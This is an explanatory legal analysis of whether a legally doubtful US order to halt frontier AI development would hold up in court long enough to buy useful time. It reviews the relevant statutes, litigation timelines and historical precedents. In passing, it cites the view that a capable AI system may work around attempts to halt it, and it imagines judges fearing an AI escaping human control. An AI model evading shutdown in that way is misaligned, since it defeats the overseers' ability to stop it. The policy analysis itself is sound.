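# Can a legally doubtful order to halt AI development buy useful time?

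## What is the argument for a halt order that may not survive in court?

A halt order is a government command to stop training, running or releasing an AI system that takes effect before any court has reviewed it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Congress has passed no law designed for this purpose, though bills are pending. A president who wanted to stop an AI company quickly would therefore have to rely on a law that Congress passed for another purpose, and the company would have a fair chance of convincing a judge that the law does not authorize the order.

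Suppose officials tell the president that a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, has a system that now does most of the company's research, and that each version is producing a better successor within days. They fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. The president orders the company to stop for 30 days, citing the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. White House lawyers expect to lose in court, but the president signs the order anyway, reasoning that the system will stay off while the company prepares its lawsuit and the judge reaches a decision.

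Joe Biden reasoned this way in public in 2021, when he remarked that litigation over a pandemic ban on evictions would at least give the government extra time to pay out rental aid. In AI policy, the closest parallels are passing remarks. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supply its technology on military terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, observed that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat could change the company's behaviour by itself. That case concerned forced supply rather than a halt, and the leverage came more from the threat than from the delay. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI restrictions would fare in litigation, distinguish policies that courts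 strike down from policies that stay in place long enough to constrain the risk. That distinction at least implies that time in force has some value.

None of this amounts to a worked-out case for a doubtful halt order. Such a case needs five premises, which are a reconstruction and not any one advocate's text:

1. The order takes effect at once.
2. Developers obey it while they sue.
3. Courts need long enough to block it for the delay to matter.
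4. Somebody puts the time to use.
5. The costs, including the damage to law and to later AI policy, are smaller than the gain.

The time an order buys is the number of days development actually stops because of it, which depends on immediate effect, obedience and judicial delay. Suppose the developer takes two days to wind down its systems after a 30-day order is issued, and a judge blocks the order at the end of the ninth day. The order has bought seven days. If the judge blocks it at the end of the third day, it has bought one. If the developer secretly carries on, it has bought none, whatever happens in court. The days gained are valuable only if they are put to use, for example by outside experts to examine the system or by Congress to pass a law.

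The premises also conflict, because a well-advised company is likely to obey the order but also to shorten the wait for a ruling. Rozenshtein, following the legal analyst Charlie Bullock, expects a company under a formal Defense Production Act order to comply under protest, since the act carries criminal penalties, and to ask immediately for a restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A weaker legal basis also makes it easier for the developer to win quickly and gives it less reason to obey in the first place. Even if the company obeys, that may not be enough. Perez points out that control over AI agents is divided among many actors, that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and that a capable system may work around attempts to halt it.

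Three kinds of court ruling determine how long the halt stays in force. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that would stop the government from enforcing the halt until a hearing. A preliminary injunction, which a judge issues after hearing both sides, would block the halt while the case goes on. A stay suspends an order or ruling, so a stay of an injunction would put the halt back in force.

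### What exactly would stop?

"Halting AI" can mean halting public release, training or internal use, and the argument is much better for some of these than for others. A halt to public release keeps a model away from customers but does almost nothing in the case above, where the danger comes from a system at work inside the company. A halt to training prevents the next model from being built, but the current one can still write code, run experiments and design its successor. A halt to internal use directly targets the work that would drive an intelligence explosion, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check because they don't see a product disappear.

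Existing law applies fairly easily to sales, exports and foreign customers, but hardly at all to what a company does on its own computers with its own staff.

Free-speech law could limit a halt order, most directly one that blocks a model's release. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because they were prior restraints, meaning government bans on speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They also note that the leading encryption case does not bind future courts, because the government withdrew before the Supreme Court could take up the issue. A halt on training could face a free-speech challenge too. Rozenshtein, writing about forced retraining, says it is unsettled whether a developer's training decisions count as protected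 editorial choices.

### How doubtful is "legally doubtful"?

The phrase covers a range, and it helps to mark three points on it.

An order is arguable when competent lawyers disagree and a court could go either way. For example, Bullock thought neither side was sure to win a dispute over the Pentagon's likeliest demand on Anthropic, which was for the same model without the contractual limits. An order is probably unlawful when the government's own lawyers expect to lose but can still sign a brief in good faith. It is known to be unlawful when the people issuing it believe that no honest reading of the statute supports it. If the president openly admits that such an order is outside the law and pleads necessity, issuing it is extra-legal action. If the president keeps quiet about it, the cited statute is a pretext.

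The weaker an order's legal basis, the more its justification depends on the time it buys. A president with an arguable order can defend it on the merits, and the days gained are still some benefit if a court strikes it down. If the order is probably unlawful, those days are much of the justification. If it is known to be unlawful, they are nearly all of it, so the case for the order depends on what happens during them.

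Recent case law moves halt orders down this scale. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous statutory text, and Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court used it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. An order to stop frontier AI nationwide would claim comparable authority. Mark and Scher conclude, partly for this reason, that a standing system of government approval for AI models would need new legislation. They add that emergency powers may allow restrictions on dangerous AI "in a true emergency", but they do not say which restrictions or how a court would decide whether the emergency qualified.

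### Four statutes, and where each one strains

The broadest survey of the possible legal authorities is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Its short answer is that existing law could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. But a 30-day halt is much more limited than a licensing system, so that answer doesn't settle whether existing law could support a halt.

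The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for the national defence. Title I, its compulsory part, contains a well-established power to make companies fill government orders first and a much wider one to make them accept contracts and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The Institute for Law & AI sketches two ways to use these powers to restrain AI development. The government could allocate AI chips only to companies that meet licensing conditions, or it could order a company that fails to meet them to prioritise work other than potentially dangerous frontier models. The institute says either use would be unprecedentedly aggressive. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

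The Defense Production Act is meant to get the government more of something, so using it to halt AI development is a strain. The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), explains that before using Title I the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. Advanced chips might pass that test if the government wanted the chips, but the test is a poor fit if the government just wants nobody to run a particular program on them. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that the act is for boosting, stockpiling and prioritising goods, and that even President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI developers to report on their models went beyond it. The Institute for Law & AI finds it legally dubious to object that the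 act covers only production and not restriction, but it was defending a duty to report, which is very different from a duty to stop.

Past practice supports Mehra. Even the uses Mehra counts as overreach, such as the orders to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and to speed up baby formula production in 2022, were meant to increase output. So was the Trump administration's October 2026 plan to use the act for fuel, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). A halt under Title I looks arguable at best if the government imposes it by allocating chips, and probably unlawful if the government simply orders a company to switch off a model.

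The Defense Production Act also needs repeated renewal. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025 (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, *Defense Production Act Lapse*, 2025). Congress revived them and later moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). It extended the act again, to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). As of 30 November, Congress had not passed another stopgap, though *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described another temporary extension of government funding as the most likely outcome. Congress would have to decide whether to extend the act as well. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a renewal to 2031, but that bill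 would let the president use Title I's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

So a president who relied on Title I in mid-December 2026 might find that it was no longer in force. Mehra recounts that when Congress let the act lapse in September 1990, President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions throughout the Gulf War.

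The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main legal basis for American sanctions, lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The act exempts "information" and "informational materials", which may or may not cover model weights. A president could use it to make foreign sales of an AI service conditional on safety tests, as the Institute for Law & AI suggests. It would be harder to apply to an American company training its own model in an American data centre, because both the threat and the activity are domestic. The government could look for a foreign connection, such as an overseas investor or customer, but blocking those transactions would not stop the training.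 The tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down also rested on IEEPA, and that ruling will not encourage judges to read the act broadly.

By contrast, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (section 606 in the US Code) has great reach but very little connection to AI. Once the president has proclaimed a war or national emergency, subsection (c) lets the president close radio stations and any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could arguably cover most of the computers, servers and data centres behind AI. If a court agreed, the president could close a data centre and so stop training, internal use and release together. But no president has ever used the power, and the government would have to persuade a judge that a rack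 of AI chips is the sort of navigational aid Congress was worried about in a statute on radio, which seems difficult.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the Commerce Department's licensing of exports with both civilian and military uses. It is the fastest of the four because the department can send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a stated activity and takes effect at once, without public rule-making. A letter sent to the chipmaker Nvidia on 26 August 2022 restricted sales of certain chips to China and Russia. "Export" can also include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States, so a measure aimed at foreigners can affect everyone. In June 2026, an export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users.

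Still, these are controls on exports, and a developer that keeps a model in-house and lets only American staff use it exports nothing. The regulations do reach some domestic conduct, because Americans need a licence to "support" certain activities, but those are activities such as weapons programmes, foreign military intelligence and chip-making in China. The regulations also don't cover most published software. An order under this act that cuts off foreign access to a model is legally arguable, but using foreign access as the grounds for stopping all training is much closer to a pretext. The developer may not be able to tell which kind of order it has received until the government explains its reasons.

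The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026 a week before the Anthropic directive, deals with the risks of frontier AI. But section 3(c), as Perez quotes it, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. A halt order therefore could not draw its authority from the administration's main order on frontier AI, and the developer's lawyers would be sure to quote the disclaimer against a halt order. Still, the disclaimer does not forbid one. It covers only its own section, a one-off command to stop differs from a standing duty to ask permission, and a president can revoke an executive order with a signature.

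## How quickly can a court block a halt order?

A halt order that the government defends well can last its full 30 days, but a federal judge can also block one within a day or two of its arrival. On 22 May 2025, for example, the Trump administration's Department of Homeland Security revoked Harvard University's authority to enrol foreign students. Harvard sued less than 24 hours later, according to TIME's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration From Barring International Student Enrollment at Harvard*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Judge Allison Burroughs issued a temporary restraining order within hours of the filing, before the government had responded.

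The developer asks for a temporary restraining order and then for a preliminary injunction, either of which would shorten the time the halt order buys. If the government loses, it appeals and asks for a stay of the injunction, and a stay would lengthen that time.

### From the order's arrival to the first ruling

The developer's lawyers first file a complaint and a request for a temporary restraining order in a federal district court. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can grant the order without notifying the government only if sworn facts clearly show that the developer will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the government can respond. The lawyers must also certify in writing what they did to give notice and why the judge should not require it. In a dispute this large, they would almost certainly call the Justice Department anyway, and the judge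 would probably hear both sides at short notice.

A restraining order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for good cause by the same length, and a longer extension needs the government's consent. In the Harvard case, Judge Burroughs extended the order of 23 May to 20 June, for a total of 28 days (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). So a developer that wins a restraining order in the first few days of a 30-day halt and then gets one extension may never need another ruling.

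While the restraining order is in force, the judge must hold the preliminary injunction hearing as early as possible, ahead of nearly everything else on the calendar. The government can also, on two days' notice, ask the judge to dissolve the restraining order. A preliminary injunction always requires notice to the government.

Rule 65 also requires the developer to post a bond, in an amount the judge considers proper, to cover the government's losses if the halt order was wrongly blocked. A company that spends billions on computing could easily afford this. The bond would also do little to protect the public, since money wouldn't undo the harm if the AI system was dangerous.

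A judge can block an order even if the president signed it. When Judge Burroughs blocked a presidential proclamation against Harvard on 5 June, the ruling bound the departments and officials who would have carried it out.

### What the developer has to show

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court confirmed a four-part test for a preliminary injunction, and judges generally apply the same test to restraining orders. The developer must show that:

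- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships favours it;
- an injunction would serve the public interest.

A weak legal basis for the halt helps the developer mainly with the first point, and *Winter* shows that a developer with the better reading of the statute could still stay shut down. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because the noise might injure whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court lifted the limits it was asked to review without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. Senior officers had sworn that crews needed realistic practice against submarines, and the Court thought this need plainly outweighed the harm to wildlife.

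The comparison with a halt order is imperfect because the Navy was resisting a judge's control over its own exercises, whereas a halt order would put the government in control of a private company's work. Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that military interests do not always prevail. Still, *Winter* suggests that government lawyers with a doubtful statute would argue mainly about the danger and say as little as possible about the statute.

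#### Lost revenue

Courts usually don't treat lost money as irreparable harm, because the loser can pay it back after trial. But a company that sues the federal government often can't recover its business losses even if it wins. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, accepted this point in one of Anthropic's 2026 cases but ruled for the Pentagon because it gave more weight to military needs, according to the order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*.

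A frontier developer would also say that it was losing its lead. Legion LegalTech, a legal-software company, argued in its suit over the June 2026 export directive that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). This argument is strongest if the government stops one company but not its rivals. If the order covers every American frontier developer, the company can complain only about losing ground to foreign ones.

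The developer should be able to prove irreparable harm. The government has a better chance on the balance of hardships and the public interest, where the judge must weigh the company's losses against a danger that may be secret.

#### Secret evidence

The closest recent test of a fixed-term halt based on secret evidence involved offshore wind. On 22 December 2025 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, part of the Interior Department, told five offshore wind projects to stop work for 90 days. According to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026), the bureau cited new classified information and argued that courts should not second-guess it at such an early stage. It refused to give the developers any details. All five won injunctions anyway, the first after three weeks and the last after six.

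Judge Royce Lamberth reviewed the classified claim under seal and found that it could not justify stopping all work on one of the projects, as WorkBoat's *Five for five court allows Sunrise Wind to proceed* reported. The National Law Review gave some of the judge's reasons in another of the cases: the bureau had waited a month after receiving the classified report, it had not explained how halting construction would reduce the risk, and administration officials had publicly criticised wind power on unrelated grounds. According to Jones Day, the judges also noticed that the government let completed turbines keep running, even though its concern was about turbines in operation.

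An AI halt ordered in good faith could avoid most of these mistakes. Officials who believed an intelligence explosion had begun would presumably not wait a month, and would stop the work they feared rather than related work. They could show the judge test results and internal logs.

But one of Lamberth's objections would apply to any order meant to buy time. Insurance Journal's *Judge Lets Orsted Resume Rhode Island Offshore Wind Project Halted by Trump* (2026) reports that, in the first case to reach a ruling, he complained that the government wanted to stop everything, at a cost to the developer of $1.5 million a day, while it made up its mind. JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026) notes that the administration had defended the pause partly as time to study the risks. A court may object in the same way if a president defends an AI halt as time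 to find out whether a halt is necessary.

### How the choice of statute changes the route

Most challenges to a federal agency go to a district court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. This is the developer's best option. A judge can set aside an order because the agency misread its statute, skipped a required procedure or failed to give good reasons, and the wind developers won largely by challenging the agency's reasons. The APA doesn't cover the president's own actions, but an agency would normally have to issue or enforce a halt.

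The export-control statute removes much of this. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything the Commerce Department does under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on judicial review. The developer can still claim that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but this is much harder to prove than an ordinary misreading of the law.

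*Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022) shows how hard it is to win an *ultra vires* challenge. The Commerce Department had barred exports to a spinning mill in Xinjiang over forced labour. The mill's owners argued that the relevant provision covered weapons, terrorism and similar threats but not human rights. They had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and had violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". The D.C. Circuit found no such prohibition. It cited a catch-all clause that lets the department take "any other action" necessary to carry out the export-control act, and it gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy. A district judge had refused an injunction in November 2021, and the appeals court did not rule until July 2022. At that pace, a developer's appeal would take about eight times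 as long as a 30-day halt.

An order can rest on a very strained reading of export law without violating a clear prohibition. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a prompt to an AI model and getting a reply is hard to describe as a "release" of technology, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. That argument could win an ordinary APA case, but in an *ultra vires* case the government could reply that no provision clearly forbids its reading, and cite the catch-all clause again.

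So the export statute gives a legally doubtful order some of the best protection in court, but it is a poor basis for stopping a company's domestic work. If a president chose it only to make the order last, the developer's American staff might still be running the system.

The government could also argue that the developer sued too early. *Bypassing Agency Adjudication* (Lipshutz, 2026) describes several doctrines that courts use to limit early lawsuits against the executive, including exhaustion, which requires people to try the agency's own procedures first. An is-informed letter is formally a demand for a licence, so government lawyers might say that the company should apply for one. A judge may have little patience with this argument if the system is already off and the department does not intend to grant a licence.

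#### Going straight to an appeals court

Some statutes send challengers directly to an appeals court, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* explains. The Hobbs Act, for example, does this for certain agencies' orders, including many from the Federal Communications Commission. If the commission carried out a shutdown under Section 706 of the Communications Act, a challenge might have to start in an appeals court.

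Here the developer is the one asking for a stay, which would suspend the halt while the judges review it. Anthropic failed to get this kind of stay from the D.C. Circuit. This route is probably slower at the start, because the developer needs a panel of judges rather than one district judge who can rule the same afternoon. The two sides may also spend days arguing over which court has jurisdiction, so a careful developer would file in both.

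#### Constitutional claims

The developer can add constitutional claims no matter which statute the government cites. It could argue that the halt restricts or punishes speech, that the government denied it due process by acting without notice or a hearing, or that the president took a power that belongs to Congress.

The judge in *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026) ruled for the company on speech and due process but not on its *ultra vires* separation-of-powers claim. The speech claim concerned retaliation, and a similar claim would be much weaker against a president who had no quarrel with the developer and acted on evidence of danger. A due process claim may not lift a halt quickly either, because if the only fault is the missing hearing, a judge could order a prompt hearing and leave the halt in force until then.

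#### Why *Trump v. CASA* matters little here

In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. The ruling does little to help a president who wants a halt to last, because courts can still give complete relief to each plaintiff who has a right to sue, and a developer that has received a halt order only needs protection for itself.

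The ruling matters more if the order covers several companies, because one developer's victory would not free the others. Each would have to bring its own case or join the first, and with so much money at stake they could do that within a day. A company that privately welcomed the pause could stay out of court and remain under the order, although it might change its mind once a rival had restarted.

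### What the government can do after losing

The government usually can't appeal a temporary restraining order, because the order lasts such a short time, but it can if the order goes on so long that it amounts to an injunction. A federal law on interim orders lets the losing side appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction at once, whether that side is the government or a developer whose request was denied.

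To restore the halt while it appeals, the government needs a stay, and *Nken v. Holder* (2009) sets the test. The court considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the first two factors are the most critical. A government that expects to lose on the law would therefore have trouble getting a stay, even with frightening evidence.

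An administrative stay avoids that problem for a while. It puts the lower court's ruling on hold for a very short time while the appeals judges decide whether to grant a proper stay. Justice Barrett (2024), in *United States v. Texas*, observed that courts have no settled test for issuing administrative stays and rarely explain why they issue them. The judges quickly decide which mistake would do more harm in the meantime. If they fear that an AI system might be about to escape human control, they could easily decide that leaving the halt in place for a few more days is the safer mistake, without concluding that the halt is legal.

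Barrett thought that administrative stays should last no longer than the judges need to make an intelligent decision, but they often last much longer. Dissenting in the same case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed five from a single appeals court that had lasted between 41 and 85 days, all longer than a 30-day halt. *The Continuing Growth of "Administrative" Stays* (Vladeck, 2025) found that the Supreme Court was issuing more administrative stays than ever, and that they lasted longer on average than before Barrett's opinion.

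If the appeals court refuses to help, the government can apply to the Supreme Court, where it has done well recently. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the court, reported that the Trump administration won relief in about 90% of its 27 substantive emergency applications in the 2024–25 term. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* put the figure at 78% for a slightly different period. A doubtful halt order could have worse odds, because the government chooses which cases to bring and could leave out its weakest ones.

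A bigger problem is that the government might win its application only after the 30-day order has expired. SCOTUSblog found that the court took an average of 14 days to decide such applications in the 2022–23 term and 28 days in the next. The developer can keep working during that time unless a justice issues an administrative stay.

### The same order, blocked quickly or not at all

Suppose the Commerce Department, acting for the president under the Defense Production Act, orders a developer to stop training and using its newest system for 30 days, starting on 1 March 2027. Assume the act is still in force. The company obeys and sues on the second day.

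| Date | The judge blocks the order quickly | The order lasts its full term |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 March | The order arrives and the company starts to wind down its systems. | The same. |
| Tue 2 March | The company sues and asks for a restraining order. Its systems are off by midnight. | The same. |
| Thu 4 March | The judge grants the restraining order late in the evening. | The judge reads the classified evidence and refuses the restraining order. |
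| Mon 15 March | The judge holds the preliminary injunction hearing. | The same. |
| Wed 17 March | The judge grants the injunction. The appeals court refuses a stay. | The judge grants the injunction. The appeals court issues an administrative stay that evening. |
| Tue 30 March | The order expires, after 26 days without force. | The order expires while the administrative stay is still in place. |
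| **Time bought** | **2 days** | **28 days** |

The statute and the district judge's eventual view of it are the same in both columns. The columns differ because of two rulings, the refusal of a restraining order on 4 March and the administrative stay on 17 March. If the government wins the first ruling but not the second, the halt ends on 17 March, after 15 days.

The timeline in the slow column requires an administrative stay of only 13 days, which is short compared with those on Sotomayor's list. The developer could ask the Supreme Court to lift the stay, but Barrett wrote that the court should not make a practice of reviewing such stays unless they last too long. Once the halt has expired, the government could also ask the courts to dismiss the case as moot, meaning nothing remains to decide. Courts make an exception for short measures that are likely to recur, but the government might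 still avoid a final ruling on whether the halt was legal.

If the government's own lawyers expect the order to lose in court, the quick column seems the safer guess. The government would have to persuade a district judge to leave a probably unlawful order in force, and then persuade an appeals court to restore it once the judge had ruled against it. But the wind cases took longer than the Harvard case, even though the government's explanation was poor. On the wind cases' timetable, a 30-day halt would have lasted at least three weeks, and in the slowest case it would have expired before the judge ruled.

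### Can the government simply issue the order again?

A president who loses under one statute can sign a new order under another. Rule 65 requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so the new order may fall outside it. If it does, the developer has to go back to court.

A second order gained almost no time in the Harvard case. After Burroughs blocked the Department of Homeland Security, President Trump signed a proclamation on 4 June that barred foreign students from entering the country to attend Harvard. Harvard amended its lawsuit the next day, and Burroughs blocked the proclamation within hours, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Judge blocks Trump order on international students* (2025). She already knew the facts, and the lawyers had already written most of their arguments.

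Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island, waited longer. In December 2025 the Interior Department stopped it for the second time, now over national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge orders restart of Rhode Island offshore wind project* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Revolution Wind Receives Court Injunction Against Trump's Stop Work Order* notes that the second halt lasted 21 days even though Lamberth was already hearing the case over the first.

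The government would have few good replacements for a blocked order to halt AI development. If a court blocked an order under the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department could send the company an is-informed letter the same day, and the *ultra vires* test would make the letter harder to challenge. But the letter would at most slow the company by shutting out its foreign researchers.

The other substitutes have problems even for a measure about foreign access. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even shakier basis for the June 2026 directive because the act exempts informational materials. The essay also considers Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign threats to American communications technology, but that order was designed for imports. A president who began with the most plausible statute would have to defend each new order on a weaker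 legal basis, probably before a judge who had just seen the previous order fail.

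## How long have doubtful presidential orders lasted?

Legally doubtful orders have lasted from no time to more than a year. The closest precedent for a halt order, a ban on evictions for unpaid rent in most of the United States, lasted 23 days. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, issued it in August 2021. President Biden's remark about litigation and extra time was about this ban.

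### The eviction ban of August 2021

The CDC first banned evictions in September 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19. It relied on a 1944 law that lets health officials order measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. Landlords sued, and on 5 May 2021 a federal district court in Washington ruled that the law gave the CDC no such power. Nine days later the court stayed its ruling while the government appealed.

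In June the landlords asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay and lost by one vote. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with them that the ban was illegal but voted to leave it in place. According to the Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), he reasoned that the ban had only a few weeks left and that those weeks would help states pay out rental aid in a more orderly way. So the deciding justice accepted a limited version of the argument for buying time. It helped that the ban had a fixed end date and that Congress had already approved the aid money.

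The ban expired on 31 July. On 3 August a reporter asked Biden whether a replacement would survive the Supreme Court. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Fighting the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), he replied that most constitutional scholars thought it would not, but several thought it might and that it was worth the effort. He added that "by the time it gets litigated, it will probably give some additional time" to get $45 billion to tenants behind on their rent.

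The CDC issued the new ban the same day, to run until 3 October. It applied only in counties with substantial or high levels of COVID-19, but by late August more than 90% of counties met that condition. An order is probably unlawful, rather than merely arguable, if most of the president's experts expect it to lose in court.

#### Why it lasted 23 days

The landlords went back to the district court, which agreed on 13 August that the stay was no longer justified. But it kept the stay in place because it felt bound by the appeals court's June refusal to lift it. The appeals court refused again on Friday 20 August, and the landlords applied to the Supreme Court the same day. SCOTUSblog's copy of the docket shows that the government had until noon on Monday to respond, and the Court ended the ban on Thursday 26 August.

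The government therefore got its 23 days largely because it had won a stay before issuing the new order. A president who halted AI development would have no such stay for a judge to defer to when the developer first asked for relief. If that judge blocked the order, the government would then have to win a stay.

The time already gained also weakened the government's case. The Supreme Court noted that officials had had three more months to distribute aid since the district court granted the stay, and concluded that their need for the ban had shrunk while the harm to landlords had grown. The landlords had argued that the only plausible reason for the new ban was to use the delay in court to pay out more aid. The majority did not address that accusation, and did not need to, because it found it difficult to imagine the landlords losing on the law.

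A judge asked to extend an AI halt could reason the same way. If the government has had two weeks to examine the system and can present few findings, it will struggle to justify two more weeks.

#### What the time was worth

The Treasury published aid payments by month, so any figure for the 23 days is an estimate. Lawder (2021), in *State, local govts disburse $2.3 billion in Aug. rental aid*, reported that state and local governments paid out just over $2.3 billion in August. If they paid at an even rate, about $1.7 billion went out while the ban was in force, just under 4% of the $45 billion Biden mentioned. The Treasury Department's *More than 510,000 Households Received Emergency Rental Assistance in September* gives a revised count of 459,000 households for August, which at the same rate would mean roughly 340,000 during the ban.

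Most of those payments would probably have gone out anyway. The number of households receiving aid had risen from 157,000 in May to 341,000 in July, according to the White House's *Biden Administration Takes Additional Steps to Prevent Evictions* (2021). It kept rising after the Supreme Court's ruling. In September, with no federal ban, governments paid nearly $2.8 billion to more than 510,000 households. Payments in Illinois rose from $62 million in August to $177 million in September. Paperwork had been holding up the aid, and the ban did nothing to speed it up. The Treasury Department attributed such increases to simpler applications and smaller backlogs.

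The ban could keep tenants in their homes while they waited for the money. Haas, Rangel and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Preliminary Analysis* that landlords filed at least 1.55 million fewer eviction cases than normal during the nearly twelve months of the CDC's bans. At that average rate, 23 days would mean about 100,000 fewer filings. This probably overstates the ban's effect, because rental aid and local bans also kept filings down.

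The wave of evictions that many people expected after the ban ended did not come. The Eviction Lab (2022), a research group at Princeton University, found that eviction filings moved closer to normal during 2021 but were still more than a third below normal at the end of the year. This makes the extra time look less valuable, because if there was no wave after 26 August, there might not have been one after 31 July either.

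The ban protected some tenants for three more weeks, but the extra time did not achieve the purpose Biden gave for it. By the end of August, states and cities had paid out about a sixth of the money Congress had approved. The other tenants had to rely on local protections and on aid that arrived later.

Smart Cities Dive reported that some localities did not honour the new eviction ban, just as some had not honoured the old one, and that landlords had filed more than 450,000 eviction cases during the earlier ban. This happened even though violators faced fines of up to $250,000 and a year in jail. It may be partly because a federal appeals court covering Ohio and three other states had already ruled against the CDC in July.

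### What Congress did in 1933 and 1952

The bank holiday of March 1933 is the best example of a doubtful order that worked. Depositors were rushing to withdraw their savings when Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March. Early on 6 March he closed every bank in the country for four days. He relied on the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act, the ancestor of the sanctions law IEEPA. Lawyers in the Hoover administration had doubted that the act allowed this in peacetime.

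Congress met on 9 March and passed the Emergency Banking Act that day. Its opening section approved what Roosevelt had already done. Approving something a president has already done without clear authority is called ratification. Roosevelt extended the closure while officials sorted sound banks from unsound ones, and the first banks reopened on 13 March. Depositors soon brought much of their cash back.

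This is very close to what defenders of a halt order have in mind. The government stopped a private activity across the country, inspected the businesses during the pause, and got a law passed before anyone could test the order in court. But nobody had much to gain by suing, because nearly every state had already closed or restricted its banks by 6 March and a bank facing a run has good reason to welcome a closure. A frontier developer with a lead over its rivals would have a great deal to gain by challenging a halt order.

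Harry Truman got less help from Congress. On 8 April 1952, hours before a strike, he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills so that they would keep producing for the Korean War. He claimed that the Constitution gave the president enough power to act, and did not rely on any statute that allowed the seizure. He reported to Congress the next day and again on 21 April, saying that it could choose a different course, but Congress took no action.

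The steel companies obeyed under protest and went to court at once. On 9 April a district judge refused them a temporary restraining order. A different judge, David Pine, ruled for them on 29 April. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, he issued the formal injunction on 30 April and the appeals court stayed it the same day. The seizure lasted 55 days, until the Supreme Court struck it down on 2 June.

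The mills kept running throughout that time, apart from a short walkout after Pine's ruling. Truman had postponed the strike by eight weeks, but the government did not get the companies and the union to settle. The steelworkers went on strike as soon as the Supreme Court ruled, and stayed out for 53 days.

#### Jackson's categories

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the steel case is still the usual starting point for judging what a president may do. According to Jackson, a president's power is:

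- greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication;
- uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, which Jackson called a "zone of twilight";
- weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in his weakest category of presidential power because Congress had passed other laws for dealing with such disputes. Farrier (2026), in *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism*, notes that Congress had also considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants.

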